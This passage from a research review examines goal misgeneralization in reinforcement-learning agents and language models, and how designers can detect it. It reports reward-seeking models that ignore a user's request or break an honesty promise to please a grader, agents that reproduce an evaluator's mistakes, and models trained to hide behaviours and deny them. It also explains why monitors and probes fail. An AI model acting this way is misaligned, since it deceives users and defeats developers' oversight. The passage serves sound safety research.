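The agent gets better at pursuing its own goal in every row, but the outcome gets worse for the designers only in the first. CoinRun resembles the last row, because an agent that runs to the end of a level picks up some coins on the way and would presumably collect more if it dodged enemies better.

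The agent that followed an "anti-expert" from sphere to sphere belongs in the first row. It did more damage with its skills intact than when an upside-down view left it stuck. This supports Ngo and colleagues, but the comparison is between two kinds of distribution shift, and nobody varied the quality of the agent's world model to measure the effect.

### When ordinary training permits the proxy goal

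Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the question more formally. A level is one complete layout of the environment, and an agent's return is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment.

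Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes the expected return over a fixed mix of levels. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorem covers any policy whose return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal.

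A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, such a policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.5 after the shift. This failure is as effective as possible, because the policy has zero regret for the proxy goal.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it. It also suggests that more training should help if better optimization brings ε below the proxy policy's loss in training, because that policy is then no longer good enough. But if no training level distinguishes the goals, the proxy policy has no loss in training, so optimization alone can never exclude it.

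### Training against regret

The second theorem replaces expected return with minimax expected regret as the training objective. The best policy is then the one with the smallest worst-case regret across all mixes of levels. The agents in this setting can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. The guarantee is weaker for agents that see only part of a level, because there may be no policy that is optimal in every level.

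In practice, regret-based training uses an adversary, a program that selects the levels on which the agent's regret seems highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries in the corner maze, the maze with cheese on a dish, and Keys and Chests. The simpler one stores the levels it selects and replays them. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of those levels.

In the corner maze, ordinary training was robust only when about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, while all the regret-based methods were robust at 1%. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers calculated by solving each level with a path-finding algorithm. It was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

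Because designers usually can't solve every level exactly, the researchers also estimated regret as the agent's best score so far on a level minus its current score there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieves a high score by luck and the estimate understates how much better it could do.

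An adversary that can only replay or slightly alter existing levels cannot help if none of them distinguishes the goals. When ACCEL's edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese anywhere in the maze, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the original training levels included none.

Another adversary searched for levels with low return instead of high regret. About 80% of the mazes it stored had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, and agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary levels. An impossible level has low return but not high regret, because no policy could do better in it.

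### Measuring skill and goal separately

A mouse that fails to reach the cheese may want something else or may simply be lost. To tell these apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured three things:

- the return in levels where the two goals agree;
- the true return, for the intended goal, in levels where they differ;
- the proxy return, for the proxy goal, in those same levels.

In both cheese mazes, agents from every training method did well where the true and proxy goals matched. Where the goals differed, proxy return was high when true return was low, so agents that missed the cheese could generally still reach the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the researchers found it hard to define a proxy return and used the average number of keys an agent was carrying. Agents were generally competent there too, except that those trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did poorly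 when keys were scarce.

Measuring true return alone can be misleading. Suppose a clumsy mouse reaches the dish in 30% of runs, the cheese in 10%, and neither in the rest, while a more skilful mouse reaches the dish in 75% and the cheese in 25%. The skilful mouse reaches the cheese more than twice as often as the clumsy one, but both mice reach the dish three times as often as they reach the cheese.

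In the maze with cheese on a dish, the researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When one level in a thousand distinguished the goals, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. When such levels were rarer, extra training had diminishing returns, and even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million.

The longer runs are therefore no evidence that practice made the agents worse at the intended goal, but they are a poor test of the argument about world models. The agents were already skilful after 200 million steps, so their knowledge of the maze may not have improved much after that. Training for 7.5 times as long also gave them roughly 7.5 times as many distinguishing levels, which could have corrected their goal directly. The researchers used only three random seeds and reported only true return.

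### Changing the strength of the proxy

Another experiment varied how prominent the dish was. The mouse receives a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical grids to encourage the agents to rely on it.

With only one grid for the dish, even ordinary training was somewhat robust when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of that grid made ordinary training significantly more likely to produce dish-seekers, but the regret-based methods performed about as well as before, and the adversary still found the distinguishing levels at about the same rate.

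A mouse with six copies of the dish grid can learn no more about its surroundings than a mouse with one, so the proxy goal became more attractive without any change in what the agents could know. Researchers could use the number of copies to adjust a proxy's strength while they vary the world model separately.

### Why better knowledge might help

Ngo and colleagues assume that the biased reward model stays the same while the transition model improves. But most agents learn about their environment and acquire their goals during the same training, so better knowledge might lead to a better goal.

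An agent can't learn to prefer an object that it can't detect, so improving its state representation would at least make it possible to learn the intended goal. Knowing the consequences of its actions can also help, and might have led the tree-chopping agent to spare the last trees.

For language models, the relevant knowledge includes what people want. Ngo and colleagues expect capable models to learn which behaviour their supervisors are looking for. A model needs this knowledge to help people, but having it doesn't give the model a reason to help. The same knowledge would help a model that aims for high ratings to exploit its supervisors' mistakes.

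In the multiple-choice experiment where the correct answer was always option A, the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut. This is some evidence that greater ability doesn't always make a proxy goal worse, since otherwise the larger models should have relied on the shortcut more than the smaller ones. The evidence is weak, because Llama 3.1-8B didn't avoid the shortcut and larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than their knowledge of the task.

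Greater capability can also help the designers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable AI systems would be better adversaries, able to find or invent the rare situations in which an agent's goal fails. Those situations could come from a simulator or a learned world model. It is reasonable to hope this will help if the designers can reward the right behaviour in each new situation. The researchers assume they can, but acknowledge that it may be difficult.

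A planner could also check its targets before pursuing them. Some agents plan by generating states to aim for, but they sometimes generate states they can never reach, or can't reach from where they are. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that most such agents pursue these targets without checking them and behave erratically as a result. Zhao trained an evaluator to estimate whether a target is feasible so that the agent can reject the impossible ones, which significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agents.

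However, a feasible target can still be the wrong one. The dish is as easy to reach as the cheese, so both would pass a feasibility check. A dish-seeking planner with such a check would waste less time on impossible plans and reach the dish more often, as Ngo and colleagues would predict. The evaluator would need information about the intended goal to reject the dish, and the agent failed to learn that information.

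### Language models that seek reward

A language model in training may learn a proxy goal that depends on knowledge of the training process. A grader, usually an automated program or another model, scores the language model's answers. The language model can try to work out what the grader will reward instead of trying to do what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. By their definition, a reward-seeker must represent the grader, or some other part of the oversight process, and let its beliefs about it guide its behaviour. Earning a lot of reward isn't enough. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

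Reward-seeking differs from the classic cases in how developers could correct it. The CoinRun agent's proxy goal was to reach the end of the level, so running there earned less reward once a few training levels had the coin elsewhere. A reward-seeker does whatever the grader rewards, so it also earns full reward in any new situations that the developers add and grade correctly. Its behaviour departs from the developers' intentions only if the grader makes a mistake, the model mispredicts what the grader will reward, or there is no grader. Training against regret has the same limitation, because a successful reward-seeker has zero regret in any correctly graded level.

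To find out whether a model is seeking reward, Højmark and colleagues change what it believes. They train two copies of it on invented documents. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then attempt the same task, and the researchers compare their choices. In expected-utility terms, the researchers change the agent's predictions, leave its utility function alone as far as possible, and infer the utility from the change in behaviour.

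The researchers could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize that as a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. It may also disbelieve an implausible statement in a prompt.

They applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

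| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any invented documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

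The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. Without this control, the trend might only have shown that later versions were better at absorbing documents.

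In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues expect models that know more about their own circumstances to discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. The o3 experiment doesn't isolate this predicted effect. The later versions had received more training of every kind in the run, so better knowledge of graders and a stronger tendency to please them may have developed together.

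vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo 3 and the model in the original study differ in many ways, including how they were trained. The result is still evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce reward-seekers.

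### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

More varied training is the usual remedy for a proxy goal such as "run to the right", but it might encourage reward-seeking. The blog post *Physics of RL* studies this in a mathematical toy model. In each environment, the simulated model either reasons about its reward or uses a skill specific to the task. Training strengthens whichever approach earns more reward, and some of what the model learns in one environment carries over to others.

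Suppose a model trains on a hundred different games. A trick for winning one game may be useless in the rest, so only that game reinforces it, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all hundred. In the simulations, even a very rare initial tendency to seek reward could become dominant if training included enough different environments.

That result holds only if reward-seeking helps the model on average and transfers between environments at least as well as specific skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that improving at a task directly never makes the model better at reward-seeking. A commenter objected that the toy model includes no penalty for learning a skill. Another pointed out that other abilities, such as arithmetic, also generalize.

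Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it across several models and training set-ups. They consider it crucial to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address them directly.

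Soubki and colleagues looked for such pressures inside a language model as they trained it on mathematics problems. They followed three features, which were patterns of activation extracted from one layer. At the start, one feature tended to accompany high reward, one tended to accompany low reward, and one was neutral. These initial correlations were associated with the direction in which the features later changed, although the size and course of the change could differ between features. If researchers could identify a feature for reasoning about the grader, they might use the same measurement to tell early on that training was about to strengthen it. Three features in one model are too few to show how reliable this method would be.

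### A direct test

None of these experiments varies both the quality of an agent's world model and the strength of its proxy goal. The maze with cheese on a dish would suit such an experiment. A run ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object, so each finished run shows which one it chose.

The simplest version of the experiment would use an agent like PlaNet. Researchers would train several reward models on mazes where the cheese is always on the dish, choose one that rewards reaching the dish, and freeze it. They would then pair it with transition models of different accuracy and run each pair in mazes where the cheese and the dish are apart. This would directly test the argument of Ngo and colleagues. But because the frozen reward model can't improve, the experiment wouldn't show whether better knowledge leads to a better goal.

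To test that, researchers would need agents that can still acquire their goals. They could first train networks for different lengths of time to predict the effects of moves, without any reward, and then give them all the same reinforcement learning. The mazes used for prediction should contain neither cheese nor a dish. Otherwise the agents trained longer on prediction would also have seen more of these objects, and researchers couldn't tell which difference had changed their goals.

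In both versions, the researchers would vary the proxy's strength by changing the number of dish grids. In the second, they would also vary the share of training levels in which the dish and the cheese are apart. They would hold the network, the planning time, the amount of reinforcement learning and the test mazes fixed. Each condition would need many random seeds, because the same training with a different seed can produce a different preference.

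Researchers could measure the mouse's knowledge by training a probe on its activations to predict where it would be after a given series of moves. This probe should outperform an equally simple one trained on the raw grids. The researchers could then intervene on the activations to check that the mouse uses these predictions. They would take both measurements before placing the mouse in any maze that separates the cheese from the dish.

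The possible outcomes look different only if the researchers measure both returns.

| Effect of a better world model | Proxy return | True return | Preference for the dish over the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues the dish more effectively | Rises | Changes little | Persists |
| The agent learns the intended goal | Falls | Rises | Weakens or reverses |
| The agent becomes more skilful with mixed preferences | Rises | Rises | Persists |

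A very clumsy mouse will bump into both objects by accident and seem to have no preference. So the researchers would have to compare each mouse with one that moves at random, and test each mouse's skill in mazes where the cheese is on the dish.

Existing studies provide most of what a test of this question would need. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the maze, two ways of varying the proxy's strength, and both returns. Richens and colleagues varied how much experience their agents had and measured the error of the world models they extracted, but without a proxy goal. The Sokoban researchers probed for plans and intervened on them, again in agents trained on the intended task. Methods for decoding beliefs from language agents could be used to check for mistaken beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues show how to change a belief and observe which goal the new behaviour serves.

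The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Four levels of world-model quality, four strengths of proxy and 20 seeds make 320 training runs. If each run took 40 minutes, as ordinary training in this maze did for Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the reinforcement learning would take about 213 hours on a single graphics processor. Their main experiments took 1,200 hours.

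## Whether competent failures are harder to detect

An agent that pursues the wrong goal skilfully doesn't crash, hesitate or get stuck, so it gives fewer warning signs than a clumsy one. Designers may still notice the failure, depending on which signs they check.

| Method | Signal it needs | Does a competent agent with a proxy goal produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on situations like those in training | A low score | No, wherever the two goals agree |
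| Monitoring for errors | Erratic behaviour | Usually not |
| Monitoring uncertainty | No clear favourite among the possible actions | Only if the situation confuses the agent |
| Detecting unfamiliar observations | An input unlike the training data | Sometimes, but so does an agent that is doing well |
| Asking the agent | An honest answer | Not reliably |
| Probes | A readable trace of the agent's target | Possibly, if the probe still works after the shift |
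| Distinguishing situations | Behaviour that fits only one of the goals | Yes, and repeatedly |

### Ordinary tests

Designers often test an agent on new situations of the same kind as those in training. This exposes an agent that has memorized its training levels, but it can't show which of two goals an agent has if both call for the same behaviour in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worry about a shift in which the levels that distinguish the two goals go from almost none of the training levels to almost all of the deployment levels.

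If a share α of the training levels distinguishes the goals, *N* test levels of the same kind have a (1 − α)^*N* chance of including none that do. If α is one in 10,000, a thousand test levels would include no distinguishing level 90% of the time. An agent that always pursued the proxy goal could then pass them all and still fail almost everywhere in deployment.

### Erratic and consistent failures

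The nearest thing to a direct comparison of clumsy and competent failures comes from robotics. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, monitored robots that had learned from human demonstrations. Such a robot predicts a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then predicts again, so successive predictions overlap. The researchers' first monitor measures how much the overlapping parts disagree and adds this up over the run:

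η = Σ_i D(earlier prediction_i, later prediction_i),

where D is a statistical distance between the two predictions for the same moments. The monitor raises an alarm when η passes a level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

In a simulated task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, where the robots mostly failed erratically, this monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. In tests where the robots mostly failed in a consistent way, it caught only 44%. The researchers then added a second monitor, a vision-language model given a video of the robot and a written description of the task. Together the two caught 93% of the consistent failures, but false alarms rose by 7%.

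The 44% isn't a detection rate for goal misgeneralization, because the consistent failures included robots that stalled or drifted off. The researchers also give the example of a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place, which is closer to goal misgeneralization. But the result shows that a monitor for erratic behaviour can miss most consistent failures. The second monitor was weaker on erratic failures, and caught only 69% of them when the boxes were unfamiliar and harder to see on video. It probably did better on consistent failures because it had the task description, since someone who thinks the goal of CoinRun is to reach the end of the level will see nothing wrong with an agent that runs past the coin.

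Agia and colleagues also tried monitors that compared what the robot saw with what it had seen in successful runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, these monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful run, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor sign of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a series of unfamiliar observations with high uncertainty about what to do. An agent that heads confidently for the wrong object in a familiar-looking room would produce neither signal.

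### Agents that ask for help

Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent's uncertainty could reveal a misgeneralized goal in time to correct it. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right and another, the "expert", with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

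The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty. Two were the probability and the raw score of the agent's most likely action, and two were the same values for the action it actually picked. The fifth was the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile made it ask an expert for help in about 20% of steps. They compared methods that asked equally often, instead of setting a penalty for using the expert's time.

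With each of the five measures, the agent got more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin, which was the actual difference from training.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that the agent may be uncertain about what to do next, without representing the coin at all. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin at the wall, so it had little or no experience of standing there while the level continued. In either case, the warning usually came after the agent had passed the coin.

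The researchers next used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that encloses the training observations in the smallest possible sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. It barely beat the uncertainty measures on the game image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's activations, although its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the coin.

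Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This significantly outperformed all five uncertainty measures and roughly matched the anomaly detector. They suspect that random requests work well because many come early, before the agent has made its mistake. In a short summary of the work, they answer "mostly yes" to the question of whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, but the random baseline suggests that the benefit came from the expert's skill and not from detecting the wrong goal.

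The image contained a better signal. The policy the researchers trained on images of the test levels called the expert when the coin appeared, and it far outperformed all these methods and even the expert playing alone. Designers could rarely build such a policy, though, because they would need to train it on situations they had failed to anticipate.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, members of the same team (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 23 methods and 19 environments. They found that no method came first in more than three environments, and that asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. The researchers also trained policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. In 15 environments, these policies generally did better when their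 inputs included the raw observation than when they used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

We can learn less about wrong goals from these results than from the CoinRun study. The changes between training and testing included larger mazes, harder CoinRun levels and blocks of new colours, which mainly test whether an agent keeps its skill. Danesh and colleagues also choose a method before deployment in a way that suits clumsy failures. They simulate deployment in the training levels, where an undertrained copy of the agent needs help and the fully trained agent acts as the expert. If the fully trained agent has a proxy goal, it will still perform like an expert in those levels, so the simulation won't include failures caused by that goal.

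Theoretical work on asking for help has concentrated on irreversible mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and tries to maximize the product of these chances. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn safely and effectively if it can ask a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, much would depend on what counts as similar, because two frames that differ only in the coin's position look nearly the same but may call for different actions.

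### Asking the agent what it knows

Designers could also train an agent to answer questions, then ask it about things they can't check themselves. Friedl and colleagues study when this works. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, truthful and honest answers are the same, so rewarding true answers looks like a natural way to get honest ones.

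The difficulty is that an evaluator, such as a human engineer, has to decide which answers are true. In one of their examples, an agent judges whether code is correct, and earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. The agent could learn to report what it believes about the code, or it could become an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the engineer would believe.

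Their Theorem 5.1 applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose that 70 of every 100 programs with a certain feature contain a bug, but the engineer overlooks most of these bugs and approves 80 of the 100. The honest answer for such a program is "incorrect", which earns 20 points per 100 programs, while "correct" earns 80. Every agent that is optimal in training therefore gives the engineer's answer instead of its own. If the engineer instead mislabelled a random 10% of programs, the honest answer would still earn the most.

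Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. The goals "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" then fit the training equally well but diverge on the subtle bugs. This is a case of the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 describes, so training may produce the evaluation simulator even though all the feedback was correct.

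Theorem 5.1 guarantees dishonesty under its assumptions, while Theorem 5.2 shows only that nobody can rule it out. Theorem 5.2 also shares Lemma 1's assumption that training doesn't favor one agent over another that is equally capable. Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that each question asks for the value of one variable. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't change the environment, and it holds only for almost all such environments.

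In this setting, better knowledge makes a failure harder to detect. An agent can reproduce the engineer's mistakes only if it can predict them. With a good model of the engineer, it can give wrong answers exactly where the engineer won't notice.

Access to the agent's internals could help, because both theorems concern feedback that depends only on behaviour. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator give the same answers in training but may compute them differently, since the simulator has to work out what the engineer would think. Friedl and colleagues suggest, as future work, using interpretability methods to provide feedback. But if developers reward an agent for satisfying an interpretability probe, the probe becomes part of the evaluation, and the agent might learn to satisfy it without becoming honest. Using the probe only to check the finished agent would avoid the training pressure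 to do so.

An agent's honest answer about its environment may not reveal its goal. A mouse that could truthfully report where the cheese is might still go to the corner. A language model's written reasoning sometimes shows its goal, but researchers have found that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Probes as monitors

To detect a misgeneralized goal, a probe would have to decode the agent's actual target, not just the state of the environment. Arghal and colleagues probed their language model for its map, its plans and its distance from the goal, but they defined the goal as the square they had assigned. A probe for distance from that square wouldn't reveal that the model was heading for a key.

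It is also hard to train a probe for the target. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, the labels "heading for the cheese" and "heading for the corner" apply to the same runs, so the probe can't learn to tell them apart. The labels differ only when the cheese is somewhere else, and then the mouse's behaviour already shows its goal. Researchers could instead train the probe on other agents whose goals they know, but the mouse's network may store its target differently, so the probe might not work on it.

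Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a more basic objection. Probing for goals assumes that someone can list the possible goals, and they doubt that this is feasible outside toy examples. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A designer who is worried about the corner may only need to distinguish "cheese" from "corner", but the objection still applies to proxy goals that nobody has thought of.

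A probe may also fail under the same shift as the agent. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly by reliability and 0 for a chance-level ranking. The table shows results for one of the better probes, which read a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

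| What the probe trained on | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of data as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probability that the model gave to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training, which beat the probe after a shift. New probes trained on the new data could still read the information, so it remained in the network, but its relationship to the activations had changed. Stacey and colleagues also found that choices such as which layer to read could make little difference on familiar data but a large one after a shift, so a designer who tests probes only on familiar data may pick a fragile one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise reports that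 probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

Some probes generalize better. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes for errors in which a language model mixes up which obligation belongs to whom. The probes detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, even when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed. With two of these changes combined, they still did better in five of the six. These changes are modest, and the probes read a fact from the prompt rather than a goal.

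In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to identifying what drives a model's choices. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of the ten facts in the input. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation that cited entirely different facts, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

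When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that used its internals. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit, and their outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the input and what values they had, rather than which facts decided the answer. A designer who treats a cheese detector as evidence that an agent wants cheese would make a similar mistake. Zhong and colleagues' models were also an easy case because the rules were simple and there were only ten facts to consider.

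Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used larger models and less tidy behaviours in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or changed activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. These tools made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations.

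### One well-chosen test

Although competence has mostly hindered designers so far, it helps them detect failures in a distinguishing situation, because an agent with a coherent wrong goal repeatedly fails in the same way. Suppose one agent makes a random mistake in one run out of 1,000, and another pursues a proxy goal in 95% of distinguishing levels, which make up one in 10,000 ordinary levels. The table shows how many tests designers would need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

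| Agent | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |
| Pursues a proxy goal | About 31,500 | 1 |

These numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A competent failure is harder to find by chance but much easier to find when designers look for it. It is also easier to interpret, because a mouse that walks straight to the corner ten times in a row shows where it is going. An agent's better world model therefore helps designers who test for the failure.

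The hard part is choosing which situation to test. The choice often starts with a suspicion about what the agent has learned. Shah and colleagues' anti-expert, for example, is an obvious test only to someone who suspects that the agent is following its partner. A readable policy, such as a decision tree, can prompt such a suspicion. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* tests its decision-tree agent on levels where both the goal and the lava that the agent must avoid have moved. Predictions from similar agents could also prompt a suspicion, and the method in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* could be used to find pairs of objects between which an agent is likely to choose wrongly.

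Knowing the agent's world model also helps an investigator discard tests in which the candidate goals would lead to the same behaviour. This may be the most practical use of environment knowledge in detection. It doesn't identify the goal, but it makes testing for it more efficient.

Designers who don't suspect a particular failure can still search for one, for example with an adversary that selects levels with high regret. For language models, using varied prompts seems to help a great deal. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tools used a second model to write many different prompts, and the most effective one raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. The same techniques without the second model did no better than ordinary conversation. But most of the improvement was on models trained on documents, and there was little on the models that were hardest to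 audit.

A fixed set of tests mainly finds the problems its designers had in mind. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator a set of transcripts from Petri, an auditing tool they ran with 106 standard scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With the transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with conversation alone, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.
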